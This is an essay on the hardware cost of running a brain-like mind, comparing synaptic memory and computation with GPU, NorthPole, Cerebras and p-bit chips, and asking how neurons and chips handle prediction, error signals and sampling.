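A point-neuron emulation of the human brain needs about 100 times as many Rubins for its memory as for its arithmetic. A program that only runs the brain's algorithm might avoid this problem, depending on how many bytes it must store and how many it must fetch each second, and Byrnes and Cannell disagree about both numbers.

An RTX 4090 can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s but fetches only about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, so a program has to do about 83 operations with each byte to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. If it does only one, the card runs at about 1% of its peak speed. This is the von Neumann bottleneck, the loss of time and energy that comes from keeping memory apart from the arithmetic circuits. Rubin has more bandwidth but can also do far more arithmetic, so it needs about 900 operations per byte at 8-bit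 precision. Cannell says the ratio was close to one for much of the era before GPUs. Manufacturers accept the imbalance because memory is much cheaper to make on separate, specialised chips.

A synapse has no such bottleneck, because it stores its strength where it uses it.

### Two calculations for one graphics card

Byrnes starts from what a person knows. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he guesses that programmers could compress GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to 100 gigabytes, and that it would still hold 100 times as much vocabulary and general knowledge as any person. That leaves about 1 gigabyte for a person, stored in perhaps a tenth of the cortex. If the rest of the cortex is equally full, the total is about 10 gigabytes:

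10¹² bytes per second ÷ 10¹⁰ bytes = 100 readings per second.

One card could read everything a person knows 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely fast enough for thought, though he has no tight argument for it. With his later limit of 100 gigabytes, the same bandwidth allows ten readings a second. That much data won't fit on one card, but it will fit on five, which together could read it all 50 times a second for about 80 cents an hour.

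He also doubts that thinking involves reading everything the brain stores. A person can look at a painting without thinking of a silly drawing that a friend made in eighth grade, then see the likeness at once when the friend mentions it. If the brain checked every memory several times a second, the person wouldn't need the hint. Most of what we know seems to stay inactive until another thought brings it to mind.

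In a comment on Byrnes's estimate, Cannell counts synapses instead of knowledge. If each of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second requires one byte from memory, the machine has to fetch 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which takes 100 cards and costs $16 an hour. The alternative is to compute over the dense grid of 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros, which takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Cannell's 100 cards can fetch the data fast enough but have too little memory to hold it. At one byte each, 10¹⁴ synapses fill 100 terabytes, and the cards have 2.4 terabytes in total. Holding all the synapses would take about 4,200 cards, which could fetch 42 times as much data as the synaptic events require. For a network the size of the brain, capacity is a tighter limit than bandwidth because a brain uses the average synapse about once a second or less, while a GPU can read its whole memory dozens of times a second. The computer engineer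 who commented on the same estimate also found that capacity was the tighter limit, calculating that 48 data-centre GPUs could do the brain's arithmetic but that it would take 960 to hold its synapses.

A list of synapses must also record what each one connects. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows 20 bits to identify the sending neuron among a million nearby ones and 10 to 13 bits for the synapse's position on the receiving cell. It puts the total at around 50 bits, or 6 bytes, per synapse. That raises the memory to 600 terabytes. A dense grid needs no addresses, because an entry's position identifies the connection, but its 10¹⁵ entries take 1,000 terabytes at one byte each. Listing only the connections that exist therefore saves less than half of the memory, though it saves a lot of arithmetic.

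### What a synapse can hold

The strength of a synapse can store information only if the brain sets it precisely. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this precision in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of tissue about six thousandths of a millimetre across, and looked for places where one axon connects to the same dendrite twice. Both synapses have received the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them.

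The paired synapses turned out to be nearly the same size, which is a good guide to strength. The typical variation within a pair was only about 8%, while sizes in the whole sample ranged over a factor of 60. That range has room for 26 distinguishable sizes, so a synapse can hold

log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the tissue with a different method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Its measure of precision came from only ten pairs, so the number of sizes could easily be five higher or lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) combined data from several mammals, including humans, and found that a spine's volume or surface area holds less information, 2 to 3 bits on average.

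At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 59 terabytes, but the brain may not be able to recall that much. Bartol and colleagues point out that a synapse responds too unreliably for one spike to reveal its strength. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* reports that a whole network can store and retrieve less than one bit per synapse if it learns in the usual way, by strengthening connections between cells that are active together. This limit holds even if each strength can take infinitely many values. The network can store more if it also grows new synapses and removes useless ones.

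*Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* also arrives at about one bit per synapse, by dividing 5 to 10 bits by ten to allow for redundancy. At one bit per synapse, the total is 12.5 terabytes. Multiplying bits per synapse by the number of synapses is itself doubtful, because synapses can hold information jointly. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds joint storage in a model network, and notes that the field had no established method for measuring what a network's connections store.

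### What people can remember

Tests of people give far lower figures. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews nearly a century of measurements and concludes that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second, or about ten letters. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The record holder in a memory contest studied random binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, about 5 bits per second.

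A person who permanently stored 10 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate 8 × 10⁹ bits, or 1 gigabyte. Byrnes's 10 gigabytes would require 100 bits per second, which he thought was probably too high. According to Scientific American, Zheng and Meister calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit comfortably on a small thumb drive.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind the Landauer limit) estimated that human memory holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe his work and estimate only what an adult knows about English. Nearly all of their 1.5-megabyte total is for the meanings of 40,000 words and idioms, at about 300 bits each. The total excludes everything a person learns by using the language.

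Byrnes raised his limit partly because of the American savant Kim Peek. According to Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, Peek knew 9,000 books by heart and read a page in eight to ten seconds. Four months after reading a Tom Clancy thriller, he could name a minor character, give the page that described him and quote several passages. At a million characters per book and one bit per character, 9,000 books come to about 1.1 gigabytes. Byrnes allows around 3 gigabytes, and possibly much more because Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

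Zheng and Meister would probably question the claim about the books. At 2,000 characters per page, Peek would have been storing over 200 bits per second, 20 times their figure for people in general. They consider the evidence for photographic memory weak, since anyone with one should easily win memory contests. But even if Peek knew every word, the books would fit in Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes.

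These tests mostly measure facts and sequences, but a person also knows how to ride a bicycle and recognise a face. Byrnes replies that programs already do decent speech recognition, image analysis and robot control, and he believes each could fit in less than a gigabyte. He asks what else could fill hundreds or thousands of gigabytes, and nobody in the discussion gave him a convincing example.

### Why the brain might need spare capacity

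Synapses might hold 12.5 to 59 terabytes, still more than a thousand times the 10 gigabytes of knowledge. Byrnes thinks repetition explains much of the gap. An image-recognition program can learn one edge-detecting filter and use it everywhere in the picture, but the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each probably has to learn to detect edges for itself. More generally, a synapse both stores information and calculates with it, so a fact that the brain uses in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. The brain may also need extra copies because its cells are noisy and sometimes die.

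Zheng and Meister give an example in which a little information changed many connections. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, so the kittens saw edges only within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the full 180. This restriction carries only log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits of information, but it partly rewired the kittens' visual cortex.

Learning is another reason for spare capacity, and one that a program can't avoid so easily. Researchers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes thinks this is because a learner benefits from keeping track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once training ends, a programmer can discard the false ones. But Byrnes also believes that a human-level AI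 must keep learning as it works, so it would have to keep at least some of them.

He guesses that fewer than 1% of synaptic events involve this extra material. If he is right, fetching it takes about 10¹² bytes per second, which one RTX 4090 can manage. The material might fill many terabytes, but a program could keep much of it on solid-state drives, which are slower and cheaper than GPU memory.

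The table shows how many Rubins would hold one mind entirely in GPU memory.

| What the machine stores | Memory | Rubins | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's original estimate | 10 gigabytes | 1 | $3.50 |
| Byrnes's later limit | 100 gigabytes | 1 | $3.50 |
| 1 bit per synapse | 12.5 terabytes | 44 | about $150 |
| 4.7 bits per synapse | 59 terabytes | 205 | about $720 |
| 1 byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 350 | about $1,200 |
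| 6 bytes per synapse, including addresses | 600 terabytes | 2,100 | about $7,300 |

An engineer's wage of $60 an hour pays for 17 Rubins, which together hold 4.9 terabytes. That is 50 times Byrnes's later limit but only 0.4 bits per synapse. A single mind that had to store everything its synapses can hold would therefore fail the feasibility test, though cheaper memory could eventually close the gap.

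### Does compact storage take more computation?

Cannell accepts that the brain may contain far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information, but he objects that a program that stores this information in less space needs more computation to use it. Suppose a program stores a million points of a three-dimensional scene. If it arranges them in a branching tree, it can find any point in about 20 steps, because 20 two-way choices are enough to distinguish a million items. It could instead train a neural network with 10,000 adjustable numbers to reproduce the scene. The network takes up much less memory, but the program has to use all 10,000 numbers to look up a single point. Cannell thinks the brain's language areas resemble the tree and a language model resembles the compact network.

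Byrnes tests this by comparing the computation behind a single thought. If the cortex performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of it does the kind of work GPT-3 does, then a thought lasting 0.3 seconds takes

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹² FLOP.

He estimates that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, the steps for producing an answer and learning from it, together take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. By these figures, GPT-3, the compact system, needs a tenth as much computation as the brain, but Cannell's argument implies that it should need more.

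Cannell answers that the brain may perform only 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the thought would take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and that GPT-3 needs about 8 × 10¹¹. Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 looks too low, since the forward pass alone takes about two operations for each of its 175 billion adjustable numbers. The brain and GPT-3 are therefore roughly tied on this measure. Cannell adds that the brain's language areas learn from about 100 times less data than GPT-3, which he attributes to their larger network. Byrnes thinks the difference comes mostly from how the brain and GPT-3 learn.

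The von Neumann bottleneck itself helps Byrnes here, because a GPU has arithmetic to spare. Suppose a program reads 10 gigabytes of 8-bit numbers 100 times a second and does one multiplication and one addition with each:

10¹⁰ × 100 × 2 = 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

That is 0.3% of the 8-bit speed of an RTX 4090, so the program could do 300 times as much work on each number before arithmetic became the limit. Cannell is right that compression adds computation, but a GPU can do a lot of extra computation on each number it fetches.

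### Fetching less, or sharing what is fetched

Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. They generate one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, an ordinary model uses nearly all of its weights, the adjustable numbers that represent the strengths of its connections. An RTX 4090 running a model with 8 billion 8-bit weights has to fetch 8 gigabytes per token, so it can generate at most 125 tokens per second for one user. At that speed, it uses about 0.3% of its 8-bit arithmetic capacity.

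The usual solution is batching, which shares each fetch among many users, much as Cannell suggested for copies of a mind. With 28 users, the same card could in principle generate 3,500 tokens per second. In practice it would be slower, because it also has to read the key-value cache, its stored data on each conversation, which users can't share.

Batching would make even a brain-sized network much cheaper to run. The 350 Rubins that hold 100 terabytes can read all of it 67 times a second. If they process every synapse 50 times a second, with one multiplication and one addition each time, each copy of the network needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At 20% of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips can run about 120 copies at $10 an hour each. With a dense grid, both memory and arithmetic increase tenfold, and each copy costs $100 an hour. All the copies have to share the same synapses, so minds that learned different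 things would each need their own, unless the program could store what each one learned as a small set of changes.

A mixture-of-experts model reduces fetching by dividing many of its weights into groups, called experts, and choosing a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, it stores nearly 60 gigabytes but reads only about 2.5 gigabytes per token. The unused experts are roughly like Byrnes's dormant memories. This design saves no storage, and batching reduces the benefit because different users need different experts.

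Lower precision means less data to store and fetch. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) describe how IBM's engineers used a little extra training to make a model as accurate with 4-bit numbers as the original was with 16-bit ones. The weights then take up a quarter of the space. Four bits is also close to the precision that Bartol and colleagues found in synapses.

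### Chips with memory beside the arithmetic

IBM designed its NorthPole chip to avoid the bottleneck. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and it keeps all of a model's weights and notes on the chip. It can fetch 13 terabytes per second from this memory, compared with 1 terabyte per second for an RTX 4090 and 19.2 for a Rubin. But the chip has only 224 megabytes of memory. It could read all of it more than 50,000 times a second, while an RTX 4090 can read all of its own memory 42 times a second.

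A server with 16 NorthPole cards runs a 3-billion-weight model at over 28,000 tokens per second in total, and each user gets a new token in under a millisecond. The cards draw 672 watts, or about 0.024 joules per token. IBM's Dharmendra Modha reported in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (dmodha, 2024) that this was 73 times as energy-efficient as a newer type of GPU when both had to respond very quickly. That condition favours NorthPole, because a GPU needs large batches to be efficient and large batches slow each user's answer.

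DeBole and colleagues then filled a rack with 288 cards. It draws 30 kilowatts and runs three copies of an 8-billion-weight model. Each copy serves 28 users, who each get a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. That makes about 30,000 tokens per second, at 1 joule each. By these figures, the rack does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second while generating text, so even with fast memory it uses less than 1% of its peak 8-bit speed. Space on the chips limits the number of users, because the chips have to hold every conversation as well as the model.

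The same limit applies to larger models. The 8-billion-weight model takes 84 cards, and gpt-oss-120b takes 440 in two racks. Every expert in gpt-oss-120b has to be on a chip, although most are idle at any moment.

Cerebras, an American chip company, gets more memory by making one chip from a whole wafer of silicon. Its third-generation chip holds 44 gigabytes and can fetch 21,000 terabytes per second. In August 2024 the company reported 1,800 tokens per second per user for an 8-billion-weight model and 450 for a 70-billion-weight model. Intel's Loihi 2 works more like the brain because its circuits send signals only when something changes. In preliminary results from 2025, researchers ran a specially designed language model on it up to three times as fast as ordinary models on a small GPU, with half the energy. The model had only 370 million weights, so the result is little evidence of how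 the chip would handle a large one.

Whether such chips would help run a mind depends on the storage estimate. About 45 NorthPole cards could hold Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes and would draw at most 2.5 kilowatts. Holding 100 terabytes would take about 450,000 cards and 25 megawatts, and the electricity alone would cost $3,700 an hour. The memory in those cards could deliver the network's synapses tens of thousands of times a second, but the brain uses most of its synapses once a second or less.

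## Modelling the world with neurons and with chips

To think, a brain or machine needs both a store of what a person knows and a generative model, which uses that knowledge to predict what will happen and changes when the predictions fail. Byrnes argued that neither neurons nor transistors are well suited to this, so we can follow the steps on each substrate to see where it is wasteful.

### Prediction and error in the cortex

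In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a scheme for the visual cortex called predictive coding. A higher area holds an estimate of what is in view and sends a prediction down to the area below. The lower area subtracts the prediction from the signal it receives and sends up only the difference, the prediction error. The higher area then adjusts its estimate, and the exchange repeats until little error is left:

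error = *x* − *Wg*
new *g* = *g* + *r* × *W*ᵀ × error

Here *x* is the incoming signal, *g* is the estimate, *W* is the grid of connection strengths and *r* sets the size of each correction. *W*ᵀ is the same grid used in the opposite direction. On a chip, one round takes two matrix multiplications and a subtraction.

Even the subtraction is harder to do with neurons than on a chip. An error can be positive or negative, and a chip needs only one extra bit to record the sign. But a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes, and one that fires once a second can hardly signal anything by firing less. The usual proposal is that the cortex has two groups of error neurons, one for signals stronger than predicted and one for signals weaker than predicted.

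In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues found neurons that behave as the theory predicts. They let mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the picture, and some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly to the mismatch. Researchers still dispute whether the whole cortex works this way, partly because cells that respond less to a repeated stimulus also respond more to a surprising one.

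A model should also represent uncertainty. Suppose a shape in the dark is a cat with probability 0.7 and a bag with probability 0.3. A noisy network could represent this by settling into its "cat" pattern 70% of the time, so that each of its states is a sample from the model. Pietro Berkes and colleagues reported evidence for this idea in 2011. As ferrets grew up, the activity of their visual cortex in darkness came to resemble its average activity while they watched natural scenes. We would expect this if the cortex draws samples from its model when it gets no input from the eyes.

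The brain uses no extra energy to produce the noise, but sampling is slow. The typical error in estimating a probability near one half is 0.5/√*n* after *n* samples, so it takes 100 samples to get within about five percentage points. At one sample every 20 milliseconds, that would take two seconds. The brain could go faster if many groups of neurons sampled at once, but this would take more cells.

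### Predicting around slow signals

A thin nerve fibre carries a spike at about 1 metre per second, while a thick one coated in myelin, a fatty insulator, can reach about 100. Crossing 15 centimetres of brain therefore takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds, plus a delay at each synapse. On a chip, a signal that travels at 30 million metres per second crosses 3 centimetres in a billionth of a second, or two to three clock cycles.

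The brain has no room to make all its fibres fast. An insulated fibre carries signals at a speed roughly proportional to its diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the cross-sectional area.

These delays matter most for movement. Visual information takes at least about 100 milliseconds to affect a moving arm, and in 100 milliseconds a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 10 centimetres. A controller that responds to the hand's old position will overshoot, correct too late and overshoot again.

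Byrnes thinks the cerebellum exists largely to solve this problem. In the discussion of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, he says the cerebellum learns to predict a signal that is about to arrive somewhere in the brain and sends its prediction ahead of time. The real signal arrives a fraction of a second later, and the cerebellum uses any difference to correct its model.

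The wiring of the cerebellum fits this account. Granule cells supply each Purkinje cell with up to 100,000 signals about what is happening now, and a separate fibre seems to carry error signals to it. Damage to the cerebellum makes people overshoot when they reach for things, as we would expect from a controller with out-of-date information. Rabbits that have learned to blink just before a puff of air reaches the eye lose this timed blink after damage to a small part of the cerebellum, though they still blink at the puff itself.

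The same trick may help with learning. Researchers connected a cerebellum-like module to a simulated cortical network and trained the module to predict feedback before it arrived. The network then learned more easily to draw digits and caption pictures. The cerebellum could therefore help with thought as well as movement, though a simulation can't show that the brain uses it this way.

One reader objected that in a feedback loop, sending a signal early also makes its consequences arrive early, so the cerebellum might learn to send it earlier and earlier. Byrnes had assumed that the cerebellum predicts less far ahead than the loop's total delay, so that it shortens the delay but never removes it.

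Another reader, commenting on *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain*, asked why the cortex couldn't make these predictions itself. Byrnes replied that he had since realised a circuit built to learn from rewards can also be adapted to learn from errors. This makes it less clear why the brain needs a separate organ for the job.

The cerebellum also does things that have little to do with delay. It adjusts how far the eyes turn when the head moves, and people have to relearn this adjustment when they get new glasses. Some electric fish have a similar structure that predicts and cancels out the effects of the fish's own electrical pulses. Prediction seems to be a good description of what the cerebellum does, but overcoming slow signals is probably only one of its uses.

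A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had none. She had learned to walk and talk, though late, and was unsteady on her feet. Most thought evidently doesn't depend on the cerebellum, and other parts of the brain can make up for some of what it does.

The cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, but most have so few inputs that leaving it out of a machine would save less computation than that number suggests. By Dettmers's figures, the Purkinje cells have about 10¹³ synapses in total, a tenth of the brain's 10¹⁴. If these synapses are about as active as the rest, leaving out the cerebellum would avoid about 10% of the brain's synaptic events. A robot would still need to predict a little, because its cameras and motors also have delays.

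### One filter or 900

The savings from weight sharing, or using one filter all over a picture instead of one for each patch, are easier to calculate.

For example, a network might apply 16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, to a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Each filter fits in 30 × 30 = 900 positions.

| | One shared set of filters | Separate filters at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | 16 × 9 = 144 | 900 × 144 = 129,600 |
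| Multiplications per picture | 129,600 | 129,600 |
| Patches per picture from which each filter can learn | 900 | 1 |

Sharing cuts the storage by a factor of 900 and gives each filter far more examples to learn from, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The computer engineer who commented on Byrnes's estimate pointed out that circuits working in parallel also need copies of the program nearby. An RTX 4090 has 128 groups of arithmetic circuits. Storing a copy of the filters for each group takes 18,432 weights, about a seventh of the 129,600 needed without sharing, and the number of copies doesn't grow with the size of the picture.

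David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in 1963 that some cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens responded to edges at particular angles before the kittens had seen anything. Genes and spontaneous activity in the eye seem to give every patch a similar start, which reduces how much each one has to learn. It doesn't reduce the storage needed, because each patch still needs its own synapses.

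Weight sharing can explain only part of the gap between the number of synapses in the brain and the amount of knowledge it holds. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the visual cortex makes up 18% of the cortex. Even if a program could store all of it using no memory, the other 82% would remain, and Byrnes says he has no equally simple explanation for most of that.

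### Sending errors backwards

When a model makes a bad prediction, its learning algorithm has to determine which connections to change. In a tiny network, for example, an input of 1 passes through two connections with strengths 0.5 and 2. The output is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, but the right answer is 2, so the error is 1.

For the second connection, backpropagation multiplies the error by the signal that arrived there, giving 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For the first, it multiplies the error by the input and by the strength of the second connection, giving 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. If the network increases each strength by a tenth of these amounts, the first becomes 0.7, the second becomes 2.05, and the output rises to about 1.44.

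The correct change to the first synapse depends on the strength of the second, which is 2 and belongs to another cell. If the change were calculated with −2 instead, the first synapse's strength would fall to 0.3 and the output would drop to about 0.6. A chip can read the second strength from memory once to calculate the output and again to calculate the change. A neuron can't send the error back along the connection that caused it, because axons carry spikes in one direction. The brain would need separate return connections that match the forward ones, and nobody knows how it could keep billions of pairs equal.

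The brain could avoid the problem by broadcasting one signal, such as a reward, to every synapse. But then each synapse gets almost no information about its own contribution, and learning becomes very slow in a large network.

Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), argued for something in between. In their proposal, the return connections push the lower area's activity towards what would have produced a better result, rather than carrying errors. Each synapse then changes according to the difference between its cell's activity with and without the push. This difference approximates the error that backpropagation would have calculated, and depends only on information available at the cell. The cortex has plenty of return connections, but the proposal doesn't establish that the brain uses them this way.

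Later experiments have made the general idea more plausible. In 2023 Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues trained mice to turn a pattern on a screen using the activity of a few chosen neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. Signals in the neurons' dendrites differed according to each neuron's role, so the neurons weren't all receiving the same broadcast signal. The recordings don't show how precise the signals are or how far back they can travel.

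The brain's method may also have advantages. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity* (2024), Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues simulated networks that first settle into the activity they should have had and then change their connections. These networks learned better than networks trained with backpropagation when examples came one at a time or the task kept changing, because learning one thing interfered less with other things they had learned. A chip can run this method too, but it has to calculate every step of the settling.

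### What matrix multiplication wastes

GPUs are very good at making many predictions at once. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and no output depends on another, so thousands of circuits can compute them at the same time. Processing inputs in batches also lets the chip reuse each weight it fetches across the batch. Training a language model suits GPUs well because the whole text is already available, so the model can predict every word of a page in parallel.

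The match is worse when few units are active. In Hawkins and Ahmad's example of a tune, only 1% of the cells respond to a note. If 1% of the 1,000 inputs are active, only 10,000 of the million multiplications affect the result, but a GPU normally does all of them because scattered zeros are hard to skip. In the brain, a silent neuron sends no signal, so it triggers no work at its synapses.

Sampling is another poor match, because each step depends on the one before. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, often running its whole network dozens of times per picture. A GPU can make many pictures at once, but it can't make one picture much faster by using more circuits.

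Chips also handle continuous learning badly. A synapse changes in place without a second copy, whereas a common training method for chips uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight at two precisions, its latest correction and two running averages. A model with 8 billion weights might run in 8 gigabytes of memory but need 128 to keep learning, even before it stores the activity that backpropagation requires. Companies therefore usually train a model and freeze it before using it. Programmers can reduce the memory needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged, though this may limit how much the model can learn.

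### Chips that sample from noise

Ordinary chips suppress the random effects of heat, so a program that needs randomness has to calculate numbers that merely look random. Several groups are instead building chips that use this thermal noise, as the brain may do.

Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, describe a design from the American startup Extropic. Its basic part is a p-bit, a small transistor circuit that switches at random between two states, +1 and −1. Neighbouring p-bits affect the odds:

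P(*x*ᵢ = +1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*β*(Σ*J*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ + *h*ᵢ)))

Each *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to a neighbour *x*ⱼ, *h*ᵢ is the p-bit's own bias, and *β* sets how strongly the connections and bias influence the p-bit relative to noise. If the weighted inputs from the neighbours and the bias add up to zero, the p-bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If 2*β* times that sum is 2, the p-bit will be +1 about 88% of the time. The chip updates its p-bits repeatedly, a process called Gibbs sampling, until the pattern across the grid is a sample from the model.

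Earlier machines of this kind used one model to represent all the data. If the data included both dogs and aeroplanes, the machine could keep producing dogs for a very long time, because it had to pass through unlikely patterns to reach an aeroplane. This problem got worse as the model fitted the data better. Extropic's design avoids it by chaining up to eight simpler models, each of which removes some of the noise left by the one before.

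Jelinčič and colleagues calculated the energy from the number of models, updates and p-bits, assuming 2 femtojoules for each update of a p-bit:

8 × 250 × (70 × 70) × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules per picture.

They estimated that this is about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU uses to make pictures of similar quality. They measured only the random-bit circuit, whose output becomes effectively independent of its past after about 100 billionths of a second. They simulated the rest of the machine on a GPU and calculated its energy use from physical models. The pictures were small black-and-white images of clothes, and the team warned against expecting the same grid of connections to handle arbitrarily complex data.

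Extropic's Z1 chip should provide a better test. The company's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that it has 269,568 p-bits, each updating more than 50 million times a second, and uses less than 1 watt. That is about 1.3 × 10¹³ updates a second, at up to 74 femtojoules each. Because the chip may use well under a watt, this upper limit neither confirms nor refutes the assumption of 2 femtojoules. Extropic had finished the design by summer 2026 and plans to give early customers access in 2027.

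The savings also depend on how often a program reads the result. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) reports that reading or writing a p-bit on Z1 takes roughly 1,000 times as much energy as updating it. A program that read every p-bit after 250 updates would therefore use about 80% of its energy on reading.

Extropic has since tried to run models closer to today's chatbots. In *Z1T* (2026), Z1 chips would do part of the work and ordinary digital chips the rest. The company estimates, again by calculation rather than measurement, that this would use less than a hundredth of the energy of an Nvidia H100 GPU. The system has to average many samples to get an ordinary number out of noisy parts, and halving the error takes four times as many samples.

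Other groups have working hardware, but only on a very small scale. *Bayesian inference with a polymer probabilistic computer* (2026) describes four physical p-bits that sampled from 16 states about as well as ideal p-bits would. According to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*, the startup Normal Computing built a board of eight linked circuits that can invert a matrix. The natural noise was too weak to drive the board, so the team had to use extra energy to add artificial noise. Normal's later chip, CN101, passed its first test, but ARIA (2026), the British research agency that funded the work, says it is unclear how far the approach can scale.

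The largest claimed energy saving comes from physicist Stephen Whitelam's simulation of a noisy circuit that reconstructs a face from static. By a rough comparison, the circuit would give off 100 billion times less heat than a digital neural network. Whitelam told Quanta Magazine that the designs so far are only as capable as small digital networks from around 1990.

A chip that sampled without using any energy would save little in today's language models. They use nearly all their energy to calculate the probability of each possible next word, and very little to pick one at random. If sampling takes 1% of a program's energy, the chip can save at most 1%. It would help much more with an algorithm that samples constantly, but few people develop such algorithms for GPUs.

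### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost for decades because processors ran them poorly, even though researchers had the main methods by the late 1980s. Hooker gives the example of a network that learned to recognise cats in 2012 using 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

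Neural networks now dominate, and other ideas may be losing out. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that diffusion models use very simple sampling steps because of the hardware, not because the method requires them. With faster sampling, each step could do more. Jelinčič and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose designers had GPUs in mind from the start.

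If the goal is only to get the brain's tasks done, it makes sense to choose algorithms that suit the chips. It doesn't matter that the brain's own methods would run badly on a GPU if matrix multiplication can do everything thought requires. But if thought needs constant sampling, scattered connections or continual learning, the low cost of running today's models is a misleading guide to the cost of doing what the brain does, because those models largely avoid the operations that chips do badly.

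Suppose a GPU had to do 100 times more arithmetic than necessary, as in the example with 1% of inputs active. Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would become 10¹⁶, which three Rubins can handle at 20% of their peak 8-bit speed for about $10 an hour. The top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹⁷, would become 10¹⁹, which would cost about $10,000 an hour. The extra arithmetic is therefore affordable if the brain's algorithm needs as little computation as Byrnes thinks, but not if it needs an amount near the top of Carlsmith's range.

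The table lists what each substrate offers for each step and how it makes up for what it lacks.

| Step | Neurons offer | Neurons' workaround | Chips offer | Chips' workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a signal | many synapses acting at once | separate return connections for predictions | matrix multiplication | large batches, to reuse each weight |
| Find the error | excitation and inhibition | separate cells for positive and negative errors | subtraction | none needed |
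| Respond in time | spikes at 1 to 100 metres per second | early predictions, probably from the cerebellum | signals at tens of millions of metres per second | a little prediction, for slow cameras and motors |
| Use one filter everywhere | a synapse that works in one place | a separate copy for each patch | repeated use of stored numbers | one copy for each group of circuits |
| Assign blame for an error | changes that depend on local activity | approximate errors, perhaps from differences in activity | exact backpropagation | memory for past activity |
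| Keep learning during use | synapses that change in place | none needed for storage | separate memory and arithmetic | frozen weights, or a small set of trainable ones |
| Skip inactive units | no spike, no work at the synapse | none needed | dense arithmetic | multiplication by zero, or models that use only some of their parts |
| Draw samples | noisy cells and synapses | many groups of cells sampling at once | calculated random numbers | many steps in sequence, or p-bits |

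## Searching and composing ideas with neurons and with chips

A model of the world can predict that a dropped plate will break. To design a plate that survives the fall, a person also has to combine ideas in new ways (composition) and look through the combinations for a good one (search). Neither neurons nor transistors perform these operations directly, but as Byrnes notes, one could still be much better suited than the other to an algorithm that relies on them. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how neurons might do composition, so we can compare the number of steps they would need with the number a chip would need.

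### The binding problem

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same ideas. If a brain represented either sentence only by activating its neurons for dogs, cats and chasing, it couldn't tell which animal did the chasing. It must also record which idea plays which role. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

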